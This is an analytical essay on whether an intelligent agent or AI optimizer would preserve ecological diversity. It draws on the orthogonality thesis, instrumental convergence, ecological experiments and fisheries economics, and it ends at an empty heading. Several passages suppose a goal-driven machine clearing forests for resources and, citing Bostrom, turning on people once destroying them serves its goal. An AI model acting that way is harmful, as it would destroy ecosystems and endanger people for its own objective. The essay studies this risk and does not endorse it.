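# Would an Intelligent Agent Preserve Ecological Diversity, and Would an Artificial Optimizer?

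## What does it mean to say that an intelligent agent would preserve ecological diversity?

Ecological diversity, or biodiversity, is the variety of genes, species and ecosystems in a place. Living things depend on one another and on their surroundings, and some writers infer from this that any sufficiently intelligent agent would protect that variety, at least out of self-interest. If they are right, a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would preserve forests and reefs, and it might leave people alone too. Zoltan Istvan, a writer on transhumanism, argued in the online magazine Merion West that an AI as intelligent as a person "would prefer a stable, biodiverse planet" to a wasteland.

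Suppose a machine's only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as it can. It stands on a forested island, where a river drives its turbines and cools its processors. The forest holds the soil in place and releases rainwater slowly, so the river stays clear and keeps flowing through the dry months. Bats pollinate some of the trees, birds spread the seeds of others, and soil fungi help feed the roots. The machine values these creatures only for what they contribute to computing digits.

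### Variety, living matter and the environment

In 1992, governments defined biological diversity in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 2. Use of Terms* as the variability among living organisms, which covers differences within a species, between species and between ecosystems. Academics have no agreed definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity*. *On the normative roles of biodiversity and naturalness in conservation* lists several stand-ins that people use, including the richness, evenness and rarity of species. An agent could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a prediction that it will "preserve diversity" is vague until someone specifies the measure.

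Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, start from Andy Stirling's three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how similar the categories are in size, and disparity is how much they differ in kind. A rodent and a frog make a more diverse pair than a rodent and a marsupial, because the two mammals are more alike.

Ecological diversity is different from the amount of life. If the machine replaced the island's forest with a single fast-growing species of eucalyptus, the island might hold more living matter by weight and still have lost most of its species. "The environment" is a broader term still. Under the Convention, an ecosystem includes its non-living surroundings as well as its living things, so the island's rock, rain and river are all part of it. The machine could therefore protect part of the environment, such as the river, while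 letting the bats die out.

Maier (2012), in *Theories of Biodiversity Value*, complains that defenders of biodiversity keep treating the usefulness of particular species as if it were the usefulness of having many. He argues that people get food from some species rather than from the diversity of species. He counts about 7,000 cultivated plants, roughly 2% of an estimated 320,000 kinds on Earth, and perhaps 40 species of livestock. These figures show that "we live off living things" is a much weaker claim than "we live off a great many kinds of living things". They don't show that the other 98% of plants are useless, because they leave out the wild pollinators and soil organisms that many crops rely on.

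### Valuing diversity as a means or as an end

Something has instrumental value for an agent when it is a means to something else the agent wants. Baum and Owe give the example of a diverse set of tools, which is good because it helps with complicated jobs. Something has final value when the agent wants it for its own sake. Many writers call this intrinsic or terminal value, but Baum and Owe distinguish final from intrinsic value. Collectors prize Napoleon's hat as an end, but only because of its link to Napoleon, so the value is not intrinsic to the hat. This distinction rarely matters for predicting what an agent will do. The useful test is whether the agent would keep a forest that no longer served its other goals.

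Many people would say that biological diversity is valuable in itself. The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Environmental Ethics*, lists diversity's intrinsic value alongside its ecological, economic and recreational value. *In defence of biodiversity* argues that the variety of life is one of several valuable features of nature, and appeals to Darwin's wonder at the forms of life.

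Two thought experiments from Baum and Owe bear on how strong this kind of value is. In the first, a capsule will survive the destruction of the universe, and they can fill it from three unknown kinds of object. They would put in one of each rather than three alike, even though nobody would be left to benefit. In the second, a genie can rearrange the whole cosmos for the best, so diversity has to be weighed against goods such as wellbeing. One of the two authors would then use diversity only to break ties, and the other would give it a small weight. They are reporting their own intuitions and warn that other people's may differ. But both conclude in favour of diversity and still give it this little weight, so an agent with their values would not reliably preserve it.

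Diversity has only instrumental value for the pi machine. That value is provisional because, as Maier puts it, the worth of a means depends on there being no other means, or only inferior ones.

### What intelligence settles about goals

An agent, such as a farmer, is anything that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. An artificial optimizer is a machine or program that searches for actions or designs that score high on some objective. A modest example is software that rearranges a chip's layout to shorten its wiring. The pi machine is both an agent and an artificial optimizer.

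Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which does not determine the ends themselves. On this view, a very capable machine would not come to care about living things simply by being clever. It could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a superintelligent paperclip maker held captive by a still more powerful AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. More reasoning power would not by itself give either one the other's goal.

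The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very dim system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also grants that there could be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. The thesis could still hold, because an agent might plan brilliantly yet lack the faculty for grasping those facts. The strongest claim about diversity is that any sufficiently intelligent agent would value living variety for its own sake. One coherent counterexample, even a hypothetical one, is enough to refute that claim, and the pi machine looks like one.

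The 2021 paper on orthogonality accepts that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals and improve them, and sometimes would. But the agent would judge any change by the goals it already has. If a machine that values computing digits came to love bats, it would spend effort on bats and compute fewer digits, so its current goal gives it a reason to avoid the change. The paper concludes that such changes would happen rarely or never outside special bargaining situations, like the captor's ultimatum to the paperclip maker.

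Another objection is that nobody will build anything like the pi machine. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the single-minded optimizer is a poor model of intelligence, because an intelligent system has to balance many values to cope with an unpredictable world, and a language model takes most of its values from the human texts in its training data. This may well be true of the systems that companies build, which might then pick up some human regard for nature, along with some human neglect of it. But the argument is about which agents are likely, and a claim about "any" intelligent agent needs an argument that covers all of them.

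### Shared means to different ends

Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some means would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine that calculates pi and one that makes paperclips have different final goals, but both need electricity and both need to stay switched on.

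Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by treating ignorance of an agent's final goals as a random draw in which no outcome is favoured over any other. A means is convergent if an agent with goals drawn this way would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. The claim about diversity is then that preserving the variety of life belongs on Bostrom's list, as a means that most agents have reason to adopt whatever their final goals.

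Bostrom did not include it, and one item he did include works against it. He argues that with mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, so a very wide range of goals would give it a reason to gather more of both. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that an agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything there, including living things, for resources. On the island, the trees that steady the river are also fuel, and they stand on ground that could hold solar panels.

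Even if ecological diversity is useful to an agent, the agent may not preserve it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and then asks how far the agent would go. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He is criticizing the argument that AIs would seize power over humanity, but anyone who argues that AIs would converge on conservation also has to show that they would pursue it, and how far. The pi machine might clear the forest even if the forest would help it, or keep only a strip of trees along the riverbank.

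Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents would pursue power by default, but he also shows that ranking an agent's options by how much power they give sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. Likewise, a standing forest keeps some options open and cleared land opens others, and which set is worth more depends on the agent's goals. For similar reasons, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats convergence as a conditional thesis, and cites the counter-argument that agents with different goals may naturally choose different means.

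### The dependence argument

The dependence argument needs four premises to show that an agent with no love of nature would still preserve it.

1. The agent's goals need a working environment.
2. A working environment needs many species.
3. No substitute is cheaper.
4. The agent is patient enough, and has enough control, to act on this.

If all four hold, an agent that reasons well will preserve diversity, or at least as much of it as its environment needs. The argument is attractive because it requires no kindness or moral insight and is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. More intelligence helps, since a smarter agent is more likely to notice what it depends on. James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, applied the argument to the whole planet when he suggested that electronic minds would need living things to keep the Earth cool.

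The pi machine has no other reason to keep the forest, so if any one premise fails, it will clear the forest as soon as clearing yields extra digits.

If the machine can move to a desert, run on sunlight and shed its heat through radiators, it still needs an environment, but a lifeless one will do. The premise about a working environment must therefore mean a *living* environment, which makes it far less obvious than it would otherwise seem.

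Or suppose the machine does need the river, and the eucalyptus plantation holds the soil just as well as the old forest did. The machine then needs trees, but not many kinds of tree. Ecologists call the useful things that living systems do, such as cleaning water or pollinating plants, ecosystem services. They call it functional redundancy when several species do the same job, so that losing one changes little at the time, though it may matter later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane's wing, because nobody knows how many can pop out before the wing stops working. For that reason alone, a cautious machine might keep species that look redundant.

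The premise about substitutes depends on comparing gains and losses, which this machine measures in digits. Suppose that clearing the forest for solar panels would add 40 trillion digits a year, and that building and running settling ponds and a reservoir to replace what the forest did for the river would use resources equivalent to 30 trillion. The machine would clear the forest for a net gain of 10 trillion. If more expensive concrete and pumps raised the 30 trillion to 50 trillion, it would leave the same forest standing.

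Finally, the machine may depend on the forest, have no cheaper substitute, and still destroy it. An agent's discount rate is how much less it values a benefit for each year the benefit is delayed. If the rate is high enough, the machine will sell the timber today to buy processors, even though the river will silt up in thirty years. A patient machine can also destroy the forest if it shares the island with a logging company it cannot stop, because the company will cut any tree the machine spares.

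If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. They are probably not independent. An agent that can engineer replacements for a forest using few resources can probably also do without living surroundings altogether, so two of the premises could well fail together, and this becomes more likely as the agent becomes more capable.

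Premises that hold today may also fail later. Bostrom warns that an agent may behave well for instrumental reasons until its situation changes, and that an agent built to calculate digits of pi would turn on people once it expected to get more digits by destroying them than by cooperating. The agent would likewise protect the forest only while doing so served its goal. The four premises also don't show that it would preserve people, because the river would run without anyone living beside it. Istvan argues that an intelligent machine would want a thriving planet, but he also expects it to find humans poor stewards of that planet and wonders whether it might resort to extreme methods against them.

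### Arguments that do not rely on dependence

According to the information argument, an agent would preserve ecosystems because they hold knowledge it may need later, so the forest could still be useful to a machine that had left the island for the desert. The legal scholar Daniel Farber made this argument in *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?* (Legal Planet, 2018).

Other writers argue by analogy that because people are the most intelligent animals and some of them work hard to save other species, a more intelligent machine might do the same, perhaps with people among the species it saves. Some start instead from evolution's long history of branching into new forms, and treat diversity as something that lasting systems produce or need. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the analogy with people in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page that accompanies their book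 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the human fondness for nature is a contingent drive, connected with everything else people happen to like, and that an AI would more likely end up with strange desires of its own.

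## Does a working environment need many species?

The second premise of the dependence argument is that a working environment needs many species. Ecologists have debated versions of this claim for more than half a century, mostly asking whether places with more species produce more living matter and whether their output varies less from year to year. In experimental grasslands, both are usually true. It is much less clear how many species are needed, and whether the species responsible for these effects are the ones in danger of disappearing.

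Suppose a farmer lives on the forested island, makes hay in a meadow by the river, and relies on the trees above the meadow to hold the soil. The farmer is not fond of plants and wants to know how many kinds are worth keeping.

### How variety can help

Species may use different resources. If one grass takes water from the top of the soil and another has roots a metre deeper, a meadow with both can use more of the water than a meadow with either alone. A study of intensively managed pastures, *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, calls this niche complementarity. A third grass helps only if it uses something the other two leave, so the benefit of adding a species shrinks as the number of species grows.

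A large set of species is also more likely to contain a very productive one. Suppose 18 plant species can grow in the meadow and one is far more vigorous than the rest. A farmer who sows one species at random has a 6% chance of picking it, which rises to 22% with four species and 89% with sixteen. If the vigorous plant then takes over, meadows sown with more species will yield more on average, even though variety contributed nothing after the first season or two. Ecologists call this a selection effect. It is a reason for the farmer to try many plants, but not to keep the others once the best one is known.

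Finally, species may respond differently to shocks. Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, set out the insurance hypothesis, which holds that having many species makes it more likely that some will keep an ecosystem going when others fail. Variety can steady output and also raise the average. For example, one grass might yield 10 tonnes of hay from a meadow in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, while another does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally common, either grass alone averages 6 tonnes, with large swings. If each always has half the meadow, the yield is 6 tonnes every year. If the favoured grass can quickly spread into the space the other leaves, the yield gets closer to 10.

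A species that seems functionally redundant can still serve as insurance. In a run of wet years, a grass that does well in dry years seems redundant because the meadow would yield just as much without it. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* describes how apparently redundant species can increase when the dominant one does badly. But the two species must be vulnerable to different things. If the same fungus kills both grasses, keeping the second one doesn't protect the farmer against that fungus.

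### How quickly the benefit levels off

A standard formula from statistics gives a sense of how many species insurance requires. Suppose n species do the same job in equal shares. Each one's output has variance s², which measures how widely it swings around its own mean, and the outputs of any two species have correlation r. The variance of their average output is then

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The variance of the average is the sum of the n variances, each s², and the n(n − 1) covariances, each rs², divided by n², which equals rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. Adding species shrinks only the second term, because the first reflects the bad years that all the species share. The table gives the variance of the average as a percentage of one species' variance.

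| Number of species | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 36 | 68 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 64 |
| 100 | 1 | 20.8 | 60.4 |

With r = 0.2, ten species reduce the variance to 28% and a hundred reduce it to 20.8%, so most of the reduction comes from the first few species. For any r below 1, n species achieve 1 − 1/n of the reduction possible with unlimited species, which is 90% for ten species and 99% for a hundred.

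The formula leaves out several things the farmer might care about. It describes ordinary fluctuations, so it doesn't cover a drought that permanently wipes out a species. It treats small and ruinous shortfalls as points on the same scale. It also covers only one job, but a farmer who needs hay, firm soil and pollinated fruit trees may need a different set of species for each.

### The Cedar Creek plots

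*Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) reports the best-known field test, at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. The researchers sowed 168 plots, each nine metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species of perennial plant. They picked each plot's species at random from a pool of 18 and weeded three or four times a year to keep other species out. Randomizing mattered because in the wild, good soil might produce both more species and steadier growth, without either causing the other. Every August from 1996 to 2005, they clipped, dried and weighed strips of vegetation. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over the decade.

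Stability here means a plot's mean biomass divided by its standard deviation over time, after removing any long-term trend. By this measure, plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one, but individual species were less stable in plots with more species. More species would therefore suit a farmer who wants a reliable total of hay, but not one who needs a particular grass every year.

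Two mechanisms explained the result. The diverse plots grew more, with 16-species plots averaging 180% more biomass than single-species plots in the last five years, and a swing of a given size is a smaller fraction of a higher mean. Averaging across species also reduced variation. A species' variance rose with roughly the 1.6th power of its biomass, so halving its biomass cut its variance to about a third. Two species with half the biomass each, if they varied independently, would together have about two thirds of the variance of one species with all of it. But Tilman and colleagues found no evidence that species offset one another's swings more strongly in the more diverse plots, though such offsetting is often what people mean by insurance.

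In an earlier paper from the same site, *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment* (2001), Tilman, Reich and colleagues reported that many of the more diverse plots outperformed the best single-species plot. The selection effect can't easily explain this, because a plot taken over by its best species should do about as well as that species does alone. So even a farmer who knew which species was best would have had a reason to sow others with it.

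The 70% figure means that plots with one species were about 59% as stable as plots with sixteen. That is a real loss, but the ecosystem didn't collapse. The experiment also stopped at 16 sown species, so it doesn't show what a meadow with 160 would gain. Morrow (2022), in *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, adds that many such experiments use small, simplified plots, often with only one level of the food chain, and that many of the plots have just a few species. Going from sixteen species to one is a poor model of a forest that loses 5% of its tree diversity.

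More biomass also does not necessarily mean more benefit to people. Morrow points out that periodic floods and fires are ecosystem processes too, and people often want less of them. agro.biodiver.se's *The final word on why biodiversity loss is bad* (2012), a blog summary of a review in *Nature*, reports that diversity is associated with a better supply of some services, while for others the data are mixed, insufficient or contrary to expectation.

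### The Bristol Bay salmon

The sockeye salmon fishery in Bristol Bay, Alaska, offers evidence on a much larger scale, though only about variety within one species. Sockeye return to breed where they hatched, so the bay's catch comes from many separate populations, and a bad year for one lake can be a good year for another. Scientific American reported in 2010 that Daniel Schindler and colleagues had analysed five decades of counts, ages and return times. They calculated that if the bay had a single population, the fishery would have to close every two or three years instead of about once in 25. The total number of returning fish would also vary more than twice as much from year to year, according to MeatEater's *Why the 'Portfolio Effect' Makes Bristol Bay Worth Protecting*.

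If "fluctuate" here refers to the standard deviation, doubling it means quadrupling the variance. The formula above gives the same fourfold difference for sixteen equal populations with r = 0.2. This is only a rough check, because the real populations are unequal and nobody tested the effect of removing any, but it suggests that a correlation of 0.2 isn't an outlandish assumption.

The study is strong evidence that an agent living off salmon would benefit from keeping many *populations* of salmon, but it provides no evidence that the agent needs many species of fish. But genetic variety is also part of ecological diversity. Schindler said in Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* that diversity within a species deserves as much attention as the mix of species, and sockeye in streams less than a mile apart have detectable genetic differences.

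The benefit can also take time to appear. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, studied nine Bristol Bay fish populations whose members differ in how long they spend in fresh water and at sea. Populations with more of this variety grew more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods. An agent who checked the results after one generation would conclude that variety was harmful.

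An agent can also lose the insurance without losing any populations, and counting populations or species would not reveal the loss. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that more than 90% of the Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin became more synchronized over 40 years, while hatchery breeding increased. Sockeye in Bristol Bay, a less disturbed region, showed no such trend. If the correlation among ten populations rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the variance of their average would rise from 28% to 64% of a single population's, which is higher than for two populations at the original correlation.

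### What longer studies have found

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support a link between diversity and stability, but they make it harder to summarize. Rodrigues, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Taxa Analysis of Long-Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity-Stability Relationship*, found the link in monitoring data on several groups of organisms, though the mechanisms differed between groups. *Nitrogen and CO2 enrichment interact to decrease biodiversity impact* (2025) reports on a 24-year experiment in which more diverse communities remained more productive and more stable even when researchers added nitrogen and carbon dioxide, although adding both together weakened the complementarity and selection effects.

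By contrast, a grassland experiment by Davidson and colleagues found no link from the number of species to stability. They added nutrients to plots and found, 12 to 22 years after the start, that nitrogen had reduced both. *Insights Into Ecology, Evolution and Global Change Responses From Very Long-Term Studies* (2025) concludes that diversity and stability can fall together because something else harms both. A farmer who noticed that fertilized meadows had fewer species and were less reliable might waste effort by resowing the lost species while continuing to fertilize.

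Stability also takes more than one form. According to *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* (2026), diversity and stability have no universal relationship. In microbe experiments, communities with more species varied less over time but lost more when the researchers warmed them. In plant experiments, communities with more species resisted drought less well, possibly because the species that grow fastest in good conditions often tolerate bad ones poorly, so a diverse community has more growth to lose. Whether the farmer should want more species therefore depends on which matters more, steady yields or resistance to a particular shock.

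### May's stability condition

In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May argued mathematically that extra species could make an ecosystem less likely to be stable. This surprised many ecologists, who had assumed that complexity made communities stable.

May considered a community of S species in balance, and asked whether the populations would return to that balance after a small disturbance. Left alone, each population would recover at a rate of 1. But any species affects any other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. When S is large, the balance is almost certainly stable if

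σ√(SC) < 1,

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is greater than 1. Roughly, σ√(SC) measures the combined push that a species gets from all the others. The pushes partly cancel because they are random, so the total grows with the square root of their number. Once it outweighs each population's own tendency to recover, a small disturbance grows instead of dying away.

For example, if a quarter of all possible effects occur (C = 0.25) and σ = 0.2, the limit is 100 species. If the effects are twice as strong, the limit falls to 25. Adding species makes the balance more fragile unless the effects also become weaker or sparser.

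I think this result is only limited evidence against the premise because of its assumptions. The most important is that species affect each other at random, which real species don't. When a fox eats rabbits, the fox gains and the rabbits lose, so the two effects have opposite signs. If such pairs have a correlation of ρ, the left-hand side of the condition is multiplied by 1 + ρ, and a correlation of −0.5 raises the limit in the example from 100 species to 400. Assumptions about population growth also matter. *Biodiversity loss may accelerate ecosystem destabilization* (2024), by researchers at McGill University and the Max Planck Institute, revisits the question with a different growth model and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

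May's condition also concerns whether every population returns to its old level, whereas the farmer mostly cares about the total. Diversity can affect the two differently, as it did at Cedar Creek, where it made individual species less stable but the total more stable. May did show that diversity doesn't guarantee stability by itself. Anyone who thinks it helps has to explain how, as the work on complementarity and insurance tries to do.

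### A few species do most of the work

Research on bees challenges the premise more directly. Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015), in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument*, combined 90 studies of 1,394 crop fields on five continents. Wild bees contributed about $3,250 per hectare to the crops, roughly as much as managed honeybees. But the researchers found only 785 species on the crops, or 12.6% of the known species in the regions studied, and 2% of the regional species made almost 80% of the visits.

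Rare bees contributed very little to crop pollination. In the four countries with official lists of threatened bees, an average of 44% of species were threatened, but these species made up only 0.3% of the individual bees on crops. The bees that did most of the pollinating were common, persisted when farmland expanded, and responded well to simple measures such as planting wildflowers. Across the studies, they were 3.2 times as abundant where land was managed for biodiversity. So a farmer who wanted pollination at the lowest cost would sow some flowers at the edge of the field and do nothing for the threatened species.

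One reply is that having many species provides insurance, and the data partly support this. A species' largest contribution in any one study was on average 16 times its mean contribution, which suggests that many bees matter only in certain years, on certain crops or in certain places. Kleijn and colleagues accept this but say it applies only to bees that can use the crop. Many bees feed on particular wild plants and wouldn't visit an apple tree even if other bees were doing badly, so they provide no insurance for apples.

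I find this answer persuasive for crop pollination, though with reservations. Visits are an imperfect measure of pollination, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the dominant bees alone would pollinate crops well enough. Some bees that are now threatened were once widespread and pollinated crops on less intensive farms. If 785 species is 12.6% of the total, then 2% is still about 125 species for a single service, though spread over five continents. So the answer to whether many species are needed is yes if "many" means dozens or hundreds, but not if it means most of them.

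### Is variety the right thing to count?

Santana (2014), in *Save the planet*, argues that conservation biology would be better off without the concept of biodiversity. Its supposed components don't vary together closely enough to be treated as one thing. A community might, for example, have many species but little genetic variation within each. Much of what people value in nature also isn't diversity. If a company fells part of an old forest and no unique species or habitat disappears, something valuable is still lost, but it is a stretch to call that a loss of diversity. Santana concludes that "biodiversity" usually stands in for some more specific value, and that conservationists should aim at that value directly.

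Santana is writing about what people should conserve, but the argument carries over easily to an agent that cares about nature only as a means. A farmer who relies on deep roots to hold a hillside should count deep roots rather than species. Morrow cites evidence that the variety of functional traits among species, such as root depth or leaf size, explains a community's behavior better than the number of species does. In some cases, one or a few dominant species seem to keep a community stable.

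*In defence of biodiversity* replies that the broad concept is still useful in science, because ecologists often don't know in advance which kinds of variety will matter. If they defined biodiversity as only the kinds that matter, they couldn't test whether a given kind matters. The paper gives the example of a plant whose flowering time varies between individuals. This variety doesn't show up in a count of species, but as the climate warms, it could help the plant keep flowering when its pollinators are active.

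Both sides can be right, depending on what the agent knows. A general policy of protecting variety is of little use to a farmer who knows that the land depends on deep roots. It is more useful when the farmer doesn't know what the land depends on, because a varied forest is more likely to include it.

### More years, more places, more jobs

Defenders of the premise can also argue that the critics look too narrowly, because a species that is redundant for one job in one place and year may be essential for another job, in another place, or during a drought. Kleijn and colleagues themselves note that, in many experiments, most species contribute in some way to how an ecosystem works.

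Suppose, as a toy example, that a region has 100 species and each combination of job, place and weather depends on five of them. If each set of five were drawn at random, ten combinations would involve about 40 species, and thirty would involve about 79. If every combination depended on the same five, the farmer would need only those five. The bees are closer to the second case, because the same few species tended to dominate across years, crops and locations within a region. The premise depends heavily on whether other services resemble pollination in this respect, and I don't know of a good reason to expect that they all do.

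Looking at larger areas can also support the critics' case. Two islands with 50 species each might have 100 species between them, or only 50 if the same ones live on both. Morrow argues that services depend on the variety within each place, which can hold steady while the world's total falls. Some large reviews of field data found that the number of species at local sites had not declined on average, because widespread species were arriving as others disappeared. Other ecologists question whether the sites were representative. If the reviews are right, an agent could keep the same 50 hardy species on every island and let all the others die out.

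Loreau, Mouquet and Gonzalez give a reason not to put the same 50 species on every island in *Biodiversity as spatial insurance in heterogeneous landscapes*. In their model, species move between places with different conditions, which can steady production across the whole landscape. When one island's climate changes, a species already suited to the new conditions can arrive from another island. If every island has the same species, there are fewer replacements to draw on. The model is simple, and the benefit depends heavily on how easily species move, so it doesn't give an estimate of how many species a real landscape needs.

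Tandena Wagner, who began a series of posts on the value of nature on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, tried to estimate how many species are needed for the services that nature provides now, leaving aside uses that nobody has found yet. For instance, Wagner guessed that a region needs about 20 species for its water supply and 15 for flood control. Adding up the services and multiplying by the number of habitat types in the world gave roughly 7,500 to 81,500 species, or 0.09% to 0.94% of all living species. Wagner had expected about 30%. Some of the inputs were based on very little evidence, and Wagner described those for pest control as pulled from thin air.

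A commenter who had written a thesis on natural capital accounting replied that this maximized short-term efficiency at the expense of resilience. Species that do the same job often respond differently to shocks, and the world's fisheries catch hundreds or thousands of kinds of fish, which helps keep the total catch steady. Wagner agreed that the estimate left out resilience, along with rare disasters, tipping points and the services that support other services, but thought that stability "caps out surprisingly fast" and suggested at least three to five species for each service. By the formula above, three to five species would achieve 67% to 80% of the available reduction in variance. Wagner wrote that even ten times the original estimate would be only around 10% to 20% of species.

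Wagner also proposed a rule of thumb: halving the number of species leaves 75% of the stability, and quartering it leaves 50%. If anything, this overstates the harm to a small meadow, since the Cedar Creek plots with a sixteenth of the species kept about 59% of the stability. Neither figure can safely be applied to a rainforest.

I think Wagner's most important concession is that the estimate assumed perfect knowledge and hand-picked extinctions. Suppose a service depends on five of the island's 100 species, and the farmer has no idea which five. Keeping 50 species at random gives only a 3% chance of keeping all five, and even keeping 90 gives only 58%. A farmer can usually do better than chance, since the bees that did most of the pollinating were also the common ones. But the grass that saves the meadow in a drought may be scarce in normal years, and a farmer who has never seen a drought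 there could easily mistake it for a weed.

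## When would a rational agent use up a living resource it depends on?

An agent can destroy a species it depends on by mistake, as when a farmer weeds out the one grass that would survive a drought. But an agent can also know exactly which species it depends on, reason well, and still use that species up. The fourth premise of the dependence argument excludes the second case by requiring the agent to have enough patience and control to preserve what it needs.

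Economists have studied this question mostly through fishing. In a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a single private owner, however impatient, would never push a fish stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. The mathematician Colin Clark disagreed. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) and an article in *Science* the same year, he argued that a sole owner who maximizes profit could choose to wipe out the species it harvests. Such an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", he wrote (quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007). According to Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, the articles caused a sensation, but economists tended to treat the result as a curiosity with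 little relevance to real fisheries.

### Fish as an investment

Suppose one person owns a lake on the island that can hold at most K = 1,000 tonnes of fish. If x tonnes live there now and nobody fishes, the stock grows each year by

F(x) = gx(1 − x/K).

Here g is the growth rate when fish are scarce and food is plentiful. The growth rate falls as the lake fills up, and reaches zero at K. An owner who catches exactly F(x) each year keeps the stock at x forever, and the largest sustainable catch comes from keeping the stock at K/2.

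Assume for now that catching fish costs nothing and that the price never changes. The owner can sell a tonne today and invest the money at a yearly return of d, which is also the owner's discount rate. Or the owner can leave that tonne in the lake, which raises the sustainable catch by F'(x) tonnes a year. Leaving more fish pays as long as F'(x) is greater than d, so the best stock satisfies F'(x) = d. Since F'(x) = g(1 − 2x/K), this gives

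x = (K/2)(1 − d/g).

If g is 5% a year and d is zero, the owner keeps 500 tonnes, or half of K. If d is 3%, the owner keeps 200 tonnes, or a fifth. If d is 5% or more, the owner keeps nothing, because even when only a few fish are left, the stock would grow no faster than money in the bank.

The table shows what different plans are worth to an owner who starts with a full lake. Each value adds the fish sold immediately to the yearly catch divided by d, measured in tonnes of fish at today's price.

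| Stock kept | Sold at once | Yearly catch | Value at d = 1% | Value at d = 3% | Value at d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 12.5 | 1,750 | 917 | 750 |
| 400 | 600 | 12 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 840 |
| 200 | 800 | 8 | 1,600 | 1,067 | 960 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a discount rate of 3%, the owner gains little by keeping any fish, because the best plan is worth less than 7% more than selling them all. If g turned out to be 3% instead of 5%, the owner would do better to sell them all.

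Under this result, the species at risk are mainly those whose populations grow slowly. An owner with a d of 5% would keep a fast-growing population, with a g of 50%, at 45% of K. Economists often give the blue whale as an example of a species at risk, because it breeds slowly compared with the returns a whaling company can get elsewhere.

### Why a patient agent may still discount heavily

The rate d can be high even for someone who isn't impatient. Suppose the owner cares as much about the next century as about this year, but can earn 7% by investing in a sawmill. Selling 1,000 tonnes of fish and investing the money would earn the value of 70 tonnes a year, while the lake can supply at most 12.5 tonnes a year. Even a patient owner would therefore empty the lake to invest in the sawmill, and would keep the fish only if no other investment paid better.

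The risk of losing the lake has a similar effect. If that risk is 4% a year, the owner has only about a 36% chance of still having the lake in 25 years. Someone who would otherwise discount at 1% should then discount the lake's future catches at about 5%, and at that rate it is best to leave no fish in the lake. The owner's risk of dying has the same effect, but only if the owner doesn't care who gets the lake afterwards.

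Other considerations lower the effective rate. If the owner expects the price of fish to rise by 2% a year, a fish in the lake gains value as well as weight, so an owner with a d of 5% should keep as many fish as an owner with a d of 3% who expects a constant price. The owner might also want the fish to exist for their own sake. Munro and Sumaila point out that a manager who gives enough weight to a species' existence will limit the catch even when the last fish is as cheap to catch as the first.

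Clark's result also assumes that money can buy a replacement for whatever the fish provided. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) explicitly assumes something similar, that the resource is not essential for survival. An owner who would starve without fish would not sell them all to buy a sawmill, so these assumptions exclude the case where the dependence argument is strongest, in which the agent can't do without the living world.

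But if that owner can't store or replace the fish, and discounts the future at a rate above g, the best plan is to eat a little less each year as the stock shrinks towards zero. The stock never reaches zero in the equation, but a real population could die out because the last few fish might fail to find mates.

### When fish become harder to catch

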